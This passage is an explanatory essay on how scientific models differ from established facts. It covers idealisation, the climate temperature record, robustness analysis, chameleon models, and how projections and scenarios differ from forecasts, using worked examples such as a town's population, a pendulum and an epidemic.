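# How scientific models differ from established fact, and how headlines misrepresent claims based on models

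## What is a scientific model, and what is an established fact?

A scientific model is a simplified representation of a part of the world, called its target system. Scientists study the model in place of the target. Astronomers model galaxies, epidemiologists model outbreaks and central banks model economies, mostly because these are too large, too slow or too dangerous to experiment on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists the billiard-ball model of a gas, the double helix model of DNA and the large computer models of the global climate as examples.

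An established fact is a claim about the world supported by independent evidence so strong that people competent to judge it no longer treat it as open. Many established facts rest on models, so a claim can come from a model and still be an established fact.

A town has 50,000 people, and a planner wants to know how many will live there in 30 years. She assumes the population grows by 2% a year. Multiplying each year's population by 1.02 gives 51,000 people after one year, 52,020 after two, and 50,000 × 1.02³⁰, or 90,568, after 30.

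This is a complete but crude model, and the town is its target system. The planner's assumptions are the starting population, the growth rate and, less obviously, that the rate never changes. A modeller may know that an assumption is true, may be guessing, or may knowingly use a false one to simplify the calculation. Philosophers call a deliberately false assumption of this kind an idealisation. The growth rate is also a parameter, a number that someone has to measure, estimate or assume before the model can give a result. The output is the figure of 90,568 people.

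With a growth rate of 1% the same formula gives 67,392 people, and with 3% it gives 121,363. The planner cannot work out the town's actual growth rate from the formula. The five digits of 90,568 come from the multiplication, not from detailed knowledge of the town.

The planner's model is an equation, which makes it a mathematical model. Scale models are physical objects, such as the small wooden car that engineers put in a wind tunnel. When an equation is too hard to solve on paper, or the parts interact in too many ways, scientists use a computer to work through the consequences step by step, which is called a simulation. To simulate the population, the planner could replace the single growth rate with 50,000 imaginary residents who age, have children, move away and die with given probabilities, then count who is left after 30 years. A statistical model starts from data. The planner could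 fit a curve to the last ten censuses and use it to estimate a growth rate with a margin of error. These kinds overlap, and a big climate model is several of them at once. Biologists also use living things as models, as when they test a drug on mice to learn about people.

### The model, its result and the claim about the world

A news report about the town could easily confuse the model, its result, and a claim about the world. The model is the rule that a population of 50,000 grows by 2% a year. The result is that such a population reaches 90,568 after 30 years, which is true whatever happens to the town because it follows from the rule by arithmetic. The claim about the world is that about 90,000 people will live in this town 30 years from now, which may well be false, since the main employer could close in year four.

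Rechecking the arithmetic does not show whether the claim about the town is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats learning about a model and learning about its target as separate tasks. Researchers find out how the model behaves by building and manipulating it, and they then have to "translate" what they have found into knowledge of the target. The translation can be hard even when the model looks like a faithful copy. Engineers can measure the water resistance of a 1:100 replica of a ship, but multiplying even a perfect measurement by a hundred could give a badly wrong figure for the ship itself. The two resistances are related in a complicated, nonlinear way that takes a thorough study to work out.

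The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* describes the philosopher Ronald Giere's view that a model is similar to its target only in certain respects and to a certain degree, and that a claim of similarity has to specify both. In his example, the positions and velocities of the Earth and the Moon are very close to those of two particles that attract each other under Newton's law of gravity. That is a good reason to trust the two-particle model on where the Moon will be next month, but not on what the Moon is made of. In Scientific American's *The Truth about Scientific Models*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder similarly writes that models leave out details, and that a good one gives robust values for the quantities it was developed for.

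For the town, then, the planner would have to argue that births, deaths and migration will together keep growth near 2% for three decades, and give some idea of how near. Old censuses bear on that argument, as do housing plans and the ages of the present residents. The formula does not. (If the planner claims only that the town will reach 90,568 *if* growth stays at 2%, which makes the figure a projection rather than a forecast, the evidence has much less to carry.)

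### What makes a fact established

Scientists use the word "fact" in two ways, according to *Science and Religion*, a text on evolution from the US National Academies. Often they mean an observation or measurement that anyone can expect to repeat under similar circumstances. They also use it for an explanation that has passed so many tests that there is no longer a compelling reason to keep testing it. An established fact in this wider sense need not have been seen by anyone. Scientists accepted that the Earth orbits the Sun because many independent measurements supported it. They accepted that matter consists of atoms for the same reason, long before any instrument could show them one.

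The standard also does not require certainty. The National Academies describe even the best-supported theories as open to refinement, but add that new evidence is unlikely to alter them substantially. Biologists no longer ask whether evolution has occurred, but they still argue about how fast it happens and through which mechanisms. So scientists can still dispute questions related to an established fact, and an established quantity can have a margin of error.

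Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that people outside a field can tell which claims have reached this point by looking at the scientists rather than the evidence. A claim qualifies if at least 95% of the scientists in the field would call it a scientific fact, provided that the field is big and diverse and has members in many countries. Vickers argues that no claim that met this test has ever been overturned. The test may be a good way for outsiders to recognise an established fact, but the evidence still establishes the fact, and the scientists' agreement is worth something because the evidence brought it about.

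A model is a tool, while "established fact" describes the status of a claim. A claim that began as a model's output can become an established fact if it gathers enough support. Claims based on direct observation can also be wrong, for example because someone misread an instrument.

### Models of data

Scientists also have to model their observations before using them to test a theory. The classic account is *Models of Data* (1962) by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, which uses a learning experiment as its example. In each of 600 trials, a signal light comes on, a person presses one of two keys, and another light then comes on above one of the keys as reinforcement. The theory under test describes an infinite sequence of trials and contains a learning parameter that nobody can observe. The experiment also includes many things the theory does not cover, from the brightness of the room to the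 phase of the Moon.

The experimenters compare the theory with only part of that. They record key presses and lights, run statistical tests to check that the reinforcing lights came on at the intended rate for every subject and throughout the session, and compare the theory with the record if it passes. Suppes called such a record a model of the data. An astronomer makes one when she discards the faulty sightings of a planet and draws a smooth curve through the rest, and the sightings alone do not determine which curve she should draw. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science*, concludes that there is "no pristine separation of model and data".

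Anyone who takes this as an admission that scientists make up their data can check that claim case by case. People have probably checked the global temperature record most thoroughly.

### From thermometer readings to a global temperature

No instrument measures the temperature of the whole Earth. Researchers estimate it from around a billion surface readings taken at weather stations, on ships and on buoys since the late nineteenth century. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, describes the usual procedure. Researchers first discard readings that are obviously wrong. They then correct for jumps and drifts unrelated to the climate, a step called homogenisation.

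The Royal Statistical Society's *Adjustment of climate data over time* illustrates the correction with Port Lincoln in South Australia, where the weather station moved from the town, near the coast, to an airport several miles inland. The airport is cooler, so simply joining the two series would show a drop in temperature that never took place. When possible, meteorologists run the old and new stations at the same time for several years and use the difference to connect the records. Otherwise, they use other stations in the region, normally at least ten. The original readings stay on file unaltered.

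Scientists then convert temperatures into anomalies, which are differences from a reference value for the same place, such as its average over a chosen 30 years. If the reference value is 24.3°C, readings of 24.4, 24.6 and 24.1°C become +0.1, +0.3 and −0.2°C. A thermometer that always reads one degree too high still gives the right anomaly, because the reference value contains the same error. Anomalies are also similar across long distances, even where temperatures differ. NASA's *This is How Scientists Measure Global Temperature* gives the example of Denver and the top of Bear Peak, a mountain 40 miles away. When Denver is 2 degrees warmer than normal, so is the mountaintop, although the two places are never equally warm.

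Researchers then divide the globe into boxes, such as 2° of latitude by 2° of longitude, and average the anomalies within each box so that regions with many thermometers do not dominate the result. Some teams leave boxes without data empty, and others fill them with estimates from the surrounding area. Finally, researchers combine the land and sea data and calculate the average for the planet.

The resulting temperature record is a model, with a target system, assumptions, parameters and an output. NASA GISS's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis (GISTEMP v4)* describes the record as "an estimate". Even the headline number depends on the choice of baseline. NASA puts 2024 at 1.28°C above the 1951–1980 average and 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 average, and both figures are correct.

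Corrections to the raw temperature readings lower the estimate of global warming since 1880, though critics have long accused scientists of producing the warming through these corrections. *How data adjustments affect global temperature records* (Hausfather, 2017) compares a global record built from the raw readings with the adjusted one. Over 1880–2016, the adjusted record warms more than 20% slower. The main reason is a change in how ships' crews measured sea temperature. Until about 1940, most crews hauled up a bucket of water and put a thermometer in it, by which time the air had already warmed or cooled the water. They then switched to measuring water as it entered the engine room. Correcting for this change raises the early temperatures by about 0.3°C, which reduces the measured warming over the whole period. Corrections on land increase the land warming by 16%, but they affect the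 global record less because most of the planet is ocean. Since 1970, the net effect of all the corrections has been to increase the measured warming by 4%.

The research teams might still share a mistake, and Parker points to two projects that help check for one. The founders of Berkeley Earth shared some of the critics' doubts, but they used far more stations and a different statistical method and got nearly the same curve. The second project, the 20th Century Reanalysis, used no land thermometers. It combined air pressure, sea-surface temperatures and a few other inputs with a weather model, and found similar warming over land, which problems with the land thermometers cannot explain. The projects provide less of a check at sea, because Berkeley Earth took its ocean data, already adjusted, from the British record, as Hausfather, who had worked on the Berkeley project, notes. Parker grants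 that the early ocean readings need more study, but finds it implausible that errors there could be large enough to cast doubt on a warming of more than 1°C.

The temperature record can settle some questions more firmly than others. It is an established fact that the Earth has warmed since the late nineteenth century. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts the average temperature for 2016–2025 at 1.26°C above the average for 1850–1900, with an uncertainty range of 1.13 to 1.36°C. Even the low end of that range is far above zero. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls the warming "certain".

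The ranking of single years is much less certain. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, compared six datasets and found that January–September 2026 was the second-warmest such period in all of them, at around 1.45°C above pre-industrial levels. (The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the climate in 2026* (2026) gives about 1.47°C.) Yet the chance that the full year would beat the 2024 record ranged from 97% in Berkeley Earth's dataset to under 20% in the European dataset, ERA5. Parker would say that a dataset can be good enough for the purpose of showing that 2015 was hotter than 2000 without being good enough to rank every year since 1880.

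People can mistake a conditional result for a fact, as when they report the 90,568 residents as though they were already on their way. They can also dismiss a well-supported result as a guess because a model helped produce it, as when they conclude from the gaps between weather stations that nobody knows whether the planet has warmed.

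## How can a model with false assumptions teach anything true?

In his 1976 paper *Science and Statistics*, the statistician George Box argued that since all models are wrong, a scientist cannot arrive at a "correct" one by piling on detail and should look for an economical description instead. The scientist "must be alert to what is importantly wrong" rather than worry about small errors. People sometimes quote Box's remark that all models are wrong as a reason to dismiss whatever a model has produced, but he thought wrong models could be useful, and gave examples from statistics. No quantity in nature follows the bell curve exactly and no relationship is a perfectly straight line, but statisticians who assume both can often get results that match the real world closely enough to use.

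The famous full sentence, "All models are wrong, but some are useful", came later. According to SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), Box used it as a section heading in a paper he presented in 1978 and published the next year. The statistician David Cox objected in 1995 that calling all models wrong is not very helpful, because a model is meant to simplify. Box's 1976 advice still holds despite that objection, because he told scientists to work out which errors matter.

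### Leaving things out and distorting them

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of idealisation, Aristotelian and Galilean. In an Aristotelian idealisation, the modeller strips away everything she thinks is irrelevant to the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a model of the solar system that describes only where each planet is at each moment. In a Galilean idealisation, the modeller makes an assumption she knows is false to simplify the problem, such as ice without friction or buyers who know everything. Many models do both. The solar system model, for example, also treats the planets as perfect spheres.

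Leaving something out of a model can make its result wrong. The philosophers Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith argue that a model without the colour of Mars contains nothing false about that colour. But for Nancy Cartwright and Uskali Mäki, leaving things out also includes omitting something that affects the result. The town planner who expects 90,568 residents makes no false statement about the town's main employer, which her formula omits, but her figure will still be wrong if the employer closes.

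A distortion is easier to defend if scientists can remove it. A physicist can add a little friction to the model of the ice and see how much the results change. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that some distortions cannot be removed without dismantling the whole model. For example, real liquids boil with a finite number of particles, but the standard theory of boiling treats the number as infinite, because the equations give no perfectly sharp change from liquid to gas for any finite number.

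The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed a condition under which scientists can apply conclusions about an idealised system to a real one. As the real system gets closer to the ideal, its behaviour must also get closer to the ideal behaviour. The pendulum meets this condition, and the size of its error is easy to calculate.

### The pendulum

An ideal pendulum is a weight with no size that hangs from a string with no mass and swings without air resistance or friction. Gravity pulls the weight back towards its lowest point with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle between the string and the vertical. The exact equation for the time of a swing is awkward to solve, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ itself, measured in radians. The two are equal only when the pendulum hangs straight down. With this replacement, the time for one full swing, there and back, is

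T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. A 1-metre pendulum should therefore take 2.006 seconds, however far it swings.

In fact, wider swings take longer. When the pendulum is 20 degrees from the vertical, θ is about 2% larger than sin θ, so the simplified force is about 2% too strong. For a swing that reaches this angle, the exact equation gives 2.021 seconds, about 0.8% more than the formula. At 90 degrees, the simplified force is 57% too strong, and the exact time for a swing that wide is 2.368 seconds, or 18% more.

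A student who times one 20-degree swing with a stopwatch will not notice a difference of 0.015 seconds. But if a clockmaker relied on the formula for a pendulum with the same swing, the clock would lose 11 minutes a day. Real pendulum clocks swing through only a few degrees. At 2 degrees the loss is under seven seconds a day, and the clockmaker can remove it by shortening the pendulum slightly. Ignoring air resistance barely affects the calculated time of a swing, so both the student and the clockmaker can do it. But a model that ignores air resistance can't predict when the pendulum will stop, because the ideal pendulum never stops.

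Physicists know these errors only because they can compare the formula with the exact equation, and nobody has an exact equation for an epidemic or an economy.

Occasionally the mathematics of a false model shows where the model will fail. *Bottoms Up* (Bechtle, Chall and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity. Fermi treated the decay as an interaction of four particles at a single point. In reality another particle, the W boson, passes between them. The resulting error depends on the square of the ratio of the momentum involved to the W boson's mass, so it is about 1% when that ratio is one tenth, and negligible in the decays Fermi was trying to describe. At energies of around 300 billion electronvolts, however, his equations give probabilities greater than one, which is impossible. Physicists therefore knew roughly where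 the theory had to fail well before they detected the W boson in 1983.

### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker, who judges temperature datasets by their intended use, has developed this idea into a general standard for evaluating models. In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), she argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose, rather than how accurately it represents its target overall. To meet this standard, a model has to suit its user, the way they use it, and the circumstances, as well as resemble its target.

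All four can affect whether the pendulum formula is good enough. The formula suits a small weight on a light string, but it fails for a target such as a swinging metal rod of the same length, for which the correct answer is about 1.64 seconds. For a user who cannot solve the exact equation, the formula may be the only option. The method matters because a student who times a hundred 20-degree swings instead of one will find a discrepancy of a second and a half, which is easy to measure with a stopwatch. Circumstances can rule out even an accurate model, since a weather service that has to publish tomorrow's forecast tonight cannot use one that takes three days to run.

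In *カメレオン*, the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2014) quotes the economist Paul Krugman making the same point. Krugman asks of an assumption, "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?"

A model can work for one purpose and fail for a closely related one. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, warn biologists against treating a good forecasting model as an explanation. They compare two models of the cycle that makes a frog's egg cell divide. The detailed one has five variables and 13 parameters that researchers have to estimate. The reduced one has two variables and three such parameters, because it replaces a network of interacting proteins with a response that researchers measured in the laboratory. Both give nearly the same oscillation. The reduced model is enough to predict how often the cell divides, but not what happens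 when a drug blocks one of the proteins it leaves out.

The detailed model has a weakness too, because many different combinations of its parameters produce a cycle of about 40 minutes. A good match to the observed cycle therefore does not show that the modellers have the right values, or even the right mechanism. Gelens and colleagues see the same problem on a larger scale in simulations that follow the molecules of a whole bacterium through its entire life. Such a simulation may forecast well because most of its parameters hardly affect the outcome, which also means that a correct forecast gives little evidence about those parameters.

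### When different false models agree

When scientists can't calculate a model's error, they can build other models with different false assumptions and check whether they get the same result. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966. He thought that no model of a population could maximize generality, realism and precision at once, so biologists should sacrifice different qualities in different models and trust the results the models share. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers now call the method robustness analysis.

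A standard example concerns pesticides. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently described a prey species and its predator with two equations. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply when left alone, a is the rate at which predators catch them, b is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, but over time the prey average m/(ab) and the predators average r/a. Strangely, the average number of prey depends on how fast the predators die but not on how fast the prey multiply.

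Suppose that r is 0.4 per year, m is 0.2 per year, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1. The averages are then 200 prey and 40 predators. A farmer now sprays a poison that kills both species at an extra rate of 0.1 per year, which lowers r to 0.3 and raises m to 0.3. The averages become 300 prey and 30 predators, so if the prey are the pest, spraying has increased the average number of pests by 50%.

The equations are unrealistic because, among other things, the prey would multiply forever without predators. But if an ecologist assumes the land can feed at most 1,000 prey, the same spraying still raises the prey from 200 to 300 and cuts the predators from 32 to 18. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same pattern in a simulation that follows individual animals instead of totals. Something similar has happened on real farms. When Californian citrus growers began spraying DDT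 in the 1940s, it killed the ladybirds that had kept an insect called the cottony cushion scale under control, and the scale came back.

Weisberg describes the method as a search for the structure that the agreeing models share. Once researchers have found it, they can say that if a population has this structure and nothing else interferes, a poison that kills both species will favour the prey. They then vary the assumptions further to find where this result breaks down.

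In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober asked why agreement among models should be evidence of anything if every model is false. The models may all share the same mistake. For example, every version of the pesticide model above assumes that the predators eat only this pest. Predators with plenty of other food might stay numerous whatever happened to the pest, and agreement among these models is not evidence about that case. Modellers also learn from the same textbooks and borrow one another's equations, so their false assumptions are seldom as independent as Levins wanted.

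Weisberg answers that agreement between models shows that the result does not come from one convenient assumption, such as unlimited growth, and identifies what ecologists have to look for in the field. It does not have to establish the claim about the world by itself. His answer seems right, though it makes robustness analysis a more modest method than Levins's slogan suggests. The pesticide result applies to a particular orchard only if someone has evidence that the predators there depend on the pest.

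### Tools, partial truths and credible worlds

Philosophers mostly agree that false models can teach something true, but they disagree about why. Some think of models primarily as tools. In *Models as Mediators* (1999), Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison argued that models are partly independent of both theory and the world, and that scientists learn from them by building and handling them. For example, the economist Bill Phillips built a machine in 1949 in which coloured water ran between tanks to represent money moving through the economy. Students could open a valve and see where the water went. Tarja Knuuttila, who calls models artefacts, goes further and argues that their value does not come only from representing something. Physicists, for instance, studied a simple model called φ⁴ at length without believing that it described anything real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of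 Philosophy, they used it to practise techniques they later needed for more complicated theories.

The tool view fits much of what scientists do, but it does not explain why some tools give true answers about the world and others give false ones. It may also count too many things as models. Bechtle and colleagues applied several accounts of models, including the tool view, to a general framework that particle physicists use to look for departures from their standard theory. They concluded that philosophers should not be too permissive about what they call a model, because physicists distinguish the framework from the specific models they may later build with it.

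Mäki answers more directly that a false model can contain a truth. His example is the economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of a single city on a flat, uniform plain with no rivers. Farmers pay more to transport goods the further they live from the city, so different kinds of farming form rings around it. No such city exists, but Mäki argues that the claim worth assessing is that distance affects land use through the cost of transport, which can be true of real cities. Assuming a flat, uniform plain excludes other influences, much as an experimenter pumps the air out of a tube to study how things fall.

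Catherine Elgin calls some models "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they help people understand the world because they are false. One of her examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, which assumes an infinitely large population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration. No such population could exist, but biologists can learn about a real population by comparing it with the model. If 10% of the copies of a gene are a certain variant, the model implies that 1% of individuals will have two copies of it. If a biologist counts 3% instead, she has reason to suspect inbreeding or some other departure from the assumptions.

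Mäki could reply that the comparison works only because the model gets the mathematics of inheritance right. Michael Strevens similarly argues that the false assumptions in a good explanatory model concern things that make no difference to the outcome. The pendulum's massless string is harmless because the mass of a light string hardly affects the swing. Angela Potochnik and Rice disagree, and argue that successful models also distort causes that do make a difference. Part of this dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Even Elgin requires understanding to be "grounded in fact", so she does not accept just any falsehood.

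Robert Sugden considers economic models, many of which seem too simple to be even partly true of any particular place. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of counter sit on a board, and each counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board usually ends up sharply divided, even when the rule allows every counter to stay where it is in a local minority. Sugden describes such a model as a credible world, one that could have been real given what people know about the actual world. Someone who sees mild preferences for similar neighbours produce segregation in the model may infer that they can do so in a real city, much as one might generalise from some cities to another. But a world can seem credible because its author describes it well, and Sugden offers no firm way to tell when that has happened.

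### Chameleon models

Paul Pfleiderer, a professor of finance at Stanford, worries about this latitude. A skilled theorist can obtain a very wide range of results by choosing the right assumptions, so the existence of a model that supports a conclusion is weak evidence for it. In *Camaleones*, Pfleiderer (2014) calls this practice "theoretical cherry picking", by analogy with choosing only the data that suit one's case.

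Pfleiderer thinks an unrealistic model can be valuable as what he calls a bookshelf model, an argument that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions. In 1958, Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller worked out what would have to be true for a company's mix of debt and shares not to affect its value, which also helped economists see where to look for reasons why the mix matters. But Pfleiderer wants people to check a model's assumptions against what they already know before they apply it. For example, a government that plans to auction radio frequencies should reject a model in which all the bidders are identical and have the same information.

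A chameleon is a model that people exempt from this check. They present it as a guide to the real economy, but when a critic questions its assumptions, they answer that it is only a theoretical model and that all models are unrealistic. Afterwards, they use it as a guide again. Pfleiderer adds that models have no motives and become chameleons through the way people use them. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, singles out a passage on how this happens as the essence of Pfleiderer's essay. In that passage, an economist, Q, shows that X follows from a set of assumptions. Others cite the work as "Q shows that X", and before long some of them treat X as a plausible statement about the world, "innocent until proven guilty".

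Pfleiderer's main examples come from banking. In a passage that himaginary quotes, he objects to a model that makes "high" leverage optimal for banks, meaning that they should fund themselves largely with borrowed money. He argues that the model ignores almost everything known to be important about banks. It may be a good bookshelf model, but a regulator deciding how much banks may borrow needs to know, among other things, what happens when a heavily indebted bank fails.

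This is a serious problem for anyone who defends models by saying that they are only tools. The best reply is that whoever uses a model has to say what it is for. Showing that a model is adequate for exploring what follows from some assumptions does not show that it is adequate for setting a limit on bank borrowing, so its defenders cannot switch between the two purposes. On this reading, Parker's standard already includes Pfleiderer's check, because the assumptions that have to be realistic are the ones the answer depends on for that purpose. For example, the small-swing assumption is acceptable in a calculation for a clock, but not in one for a pendulum that swings to 90 degrees.

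Some economists, following Milton Friedman, say that nobody should judge whether a model's assumptions are realistic enough, and that its predictions are the only fair test of it. Others worry that such judgements are subjective. Pfleiderer answers that everyone already makes them. For example, no economist would test whether the height of male actors determines next year's inflation rate, although nobody has formally refuted the idea. He accepts that reasonable people will differ over less silly cases.

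Friedman's position is strongest where predictions are easy to check. Quantum mechanics conflicts with common sense and would probably have failed a test of realism, but physicists accept it because its predictions match measurements to many decimal places. Economists' predictions are rarely so easy to check. To test whether one thing causes another, economists usually need an outside event that changes the supposed cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and such natural experiments are scarce. The regulator may have to decide long before the evidence is available, when she can judge the bank model by little except its assumptions.

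## What does a model's prediction assert?

A model's assumptions are part of its predictions. The full prediction is that the outcome will lie in a certain range if the model is adequate for its purpose, the parameters have the values the modeller gave them, and the scenario occurs. A scenario is a course of events, such as a path of emissions or a lockdown that starts on a given date, that the modeller uses as an input without claiming it will happen.

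The planner's full statement would be that the town will have between 67,000 and 121,000 people in 30 years if a constant growth rate describes it well enough, that rate is between 1% and 3%, and the main employer stays open. Anyone who repeats only the population range makes a much stronger claim than the planner did.

The planner has to defend the formula and the growth rates, because she offers them as a description of the town. She does not have to defend the scenario in the same way, since she can work out what would happen if a new railway line opened without believing that anyone will build it.

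### Models as conditionals

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2019), in *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals*, argues that the result of a piece of modelling can usually be written as "if A, then C", where A contains all the model's assumptions. For example, if a weight with no size hung from a 1-metre string with no mass, each small swing would take 2.006 seconds. No such pendulum exists, so this is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something false were true. Godfrey-Smith explains how it can still help with a real pendulum in five steps:

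1. If A, then C. (The modeller works this out from the model.)
2. If something is approximately A, then it will do approximately C.
3. So either this pendulum is not approximately A, or it will do approximately C.
4. This pendulum is approximately A. (Someone has to check.)
5. So it will do approximately C.

Step 2 does not follow logically from step 1. A credit card number with one wrong digit is approximately right, but it does not work at all. The inference is reasonable for the pendulum because the pendulum meets Laymon's condition, so a small departure from the ideal changes the swing only slightly. For other models, the modeller needs another reason for the inference, and Godfrey-Smith thinks robustness analysis can sometimes provide one.

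Certainty in the mathematics does not make the conclusion certain. It is certain that 7 + 5 = 12, but if someone puts seven marbles on a table and adds five, the number then on the table depends on the marbles and the table. Some philosophers doubt that counterfactuals about physical things are ever strictly true. Alan Hájek argues that nearly all of them are false, because even if the condition had been met, the stated result might not have followed, though he thinks that many can be rescued by restating them in terms of probability. Godfrey-Smith's account does not depend on whether counterfactuals are strictly true, and he is sympathetic to the view that one can be a good or bad guide without being true or false.

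Arnon Levy and Adam Toon argue instead that a model is directly about its target. On their view, a modeller describes a real pendulum as simpler than it is, rather than studying an imaginary pendulum and then comparing it with the real one. Levy adds that such a description can be partly true, which is different from being approximately true. The ideal gas model, for instance, combines true statements about real gases with false ones, and people learn from it by setting the false ones aside.

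Godfrey-Smith objects that scientists also build models of no system in particular, and often explore a model before looking for something to compare it with. He allows that the two accounts may turn out to be equivalent in a way that isn't obvious. For numerical predictions, the conditional account seems more useful. Readers can easily ask whether the town is close enough to the planner's assumptions for "90,568 residents" to be roughly right, but they would struggle to say which part of that figure is true. Levy's account works better for claims about mechanisms, such as the claim that transport costs affect how people use land.

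### From "what if" to "what will"

To turn conditional claims into a claim about what will happen, someone has to add the probability of each scenario. If Y is an outcome and the scenarios S cover every possibility without overlapping, then

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | S) × P(S)

where P(Y | S) is the probability of the outcome if scenario S occurs, P(S) is the probability of that scenario, and Σ means adding up over all the scenarios.

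Suppose a model of an epidemic gives 100,000 deaths if the government takes no measures and 10,000 if it does, and there is a 5% chance that it takes none. If both figures are exact, the probability of more than 50,000 deaths is (1 × 0.05) + (0 × 0.95), or 5%. The expected number of deaths uses the same weights:

(0.05 × 100,000) + (0.95 × 10,000) = 5,000 + 9,500 = 14,500

Neither 100,000 nor 10,000 is a forecast, because each leaves out how likely its scenario is. The 14,500 is an average weighted by those probabilities, but neither scenario would produce that number of deaths. A forecaster would tell people more by giving both outcomes with their probabilities.

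The 5% also does not come from the epidemic model, because it is a judgement about what politicians will do. If the chance of no measures were 50%, the expected number of deaths would be 55,000, with no change to the model. A minister deciding whether to act needs to compare 100,000 deaths with 10,000, and she does not need P(S) to do that. As Hossenfelder points out in Scientific American, people consult such models to decide what to do, so the modellers cannot know in advance which scenario will occur. The scenario can also depend on natural events that nobody can yet predict, such as volcanic eruptions, which affect global temperatures.

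Many modellers refuse to give P(S). The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. It assigned them no probabilities and stated that there was "no single most likely, 'central', or 'best-guess' scenario". Emissions over a century depend on population, technology and politics, and there is no record of similar centuries from which to calculate how often each path occurs. The IPCC's glossary (2024) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes.

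Giving every scenario the same weight does not solve the problem, because the forecast then depends on how the modellers divide the scenarios. In the epidemic example, equal weights on the two scenarios give 55,000 expected deaths. If the modellers split "measures" into early closing of schools and early closing of offices, with 10,000 deaths in each, equal weights give 40,000.

Others think that experts should estimate the probabilities anyway. In a set of slides, Van Vuuren and Riahi describe both positions. Supporters of scenarios without probabilities see them as a way to explore possible futures, while opponents see no value in giving users "just a set of scenarios" and say that experts have a duty to work out which assumptions are most likely. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* offers a method that compares the emissions behind each of the main climate scenarios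 with the range of emissions from simulations that include probabilities for their inputs. The long argument over RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, is also partly about how likely it is.

The opponents rightly point out that an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall will weigh the scenarios somehow, and that she probably knows less about future emissions than the people who wrote the scenarios. But any probabilities that experts give her are a judgement separate from the climate model's results, and she should be able to change them without rerunning the model.

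### Forecasts, projections and reasonable worst cases

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with or without a probability. The IPCC defines a climate prediction or forecast as an attempt to estimate "the actual evolution of the climate", starting from a particular state. CPUC's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* reproduces this definition for California's utilities. A projection is a model's result for a stated scenario. The Joint Research Centre's *Climate projection*, also based on the IPCC, distinguishes projections by their dependence on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized". People often use "prediction" for both.

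A reasonable worst case is a scenario that planners choose because it is bad but plausible enough to prepare for. A hospital might use one to decide how many beds to keep in reserve. The scenario is not the most likely outcome, and planners who use it properly expect to have empty beds. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse makes this point in Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* (2021), but adds that his colleagues have not worked out exactly how people should interpret a reasonable worst case.

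These words mean different things in different fields. The statistician Thomas House told Full Fact that an epidemic projection shows the next week or two if things carry on as they are, while a scenario explores what could happen over the next year. A climate scientist would call both results projections, because "things carry on as they are" is also a scenario. A 2020 article in Time gives a different reason for avoiding the word "prediction", saying it implies more accuracy and certainty than many models provide. That reason is weaker, because a forecast can be very uncertain, as a 30% chance of rain is.

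Climate scientists do not use "prediction" and "projection" consistently either. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch surveyed them in 2008 and found that about 29% associated projections with probable developments and about 20% associated predictions with possible ones, both contrary to the IPCC's usage. Bray (2013), in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, reports that the figures were 28% and 16% when the survey was repeated five years later. The repeat survey also asked what scientists are more inclined to make from a scenario simulation. About 35% of respondents with up to five years of experience answered "a prediction", compared with 15% of those with more than 15 years. The figure was 12% for people who had worked with the IPCC and 23% for those who had not.

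In the comments below Bray's article, the climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. called the distinction false, arguing that a projection is just a "what if" prediction. He also complained that researchers who study the effects of climate change often use projections to claim that something "will" happen. Von Storch replied that terminology is a matter of agreement, and that the important difference is between a possible outcome and a probable one.

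Pielke is right that a projection is a kind of prediction, but the term "projection" is still useful because readers need some way to tell whether a claim depends on a scenario. Von Storch's contrast between possible and probable may add to the confusion. An outcome such as the 100,000 deaths can be very probable if no measures are taken, even when that scenario is itself unlikely.

The term "prediction interval" can mislead even careful readers. In statistics, it means a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. A modeller can calculate one for any scenario, but the probability then applies only if that scenario happens. Full Fact found that the committee of modellers advising the British government described some of its results as "neither forecasts nor predictions", but gave prediction intervals for deaths and infections under the government's reopening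 plan. Suppose the 95% interval for an epidemic without measures is 80,000 to 120,000 deaths. If there is a 5% chance of no measures, and measures would keep deaths below 80,000, the chance that the actual number falls in the interval is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%.

### One result stated four ways

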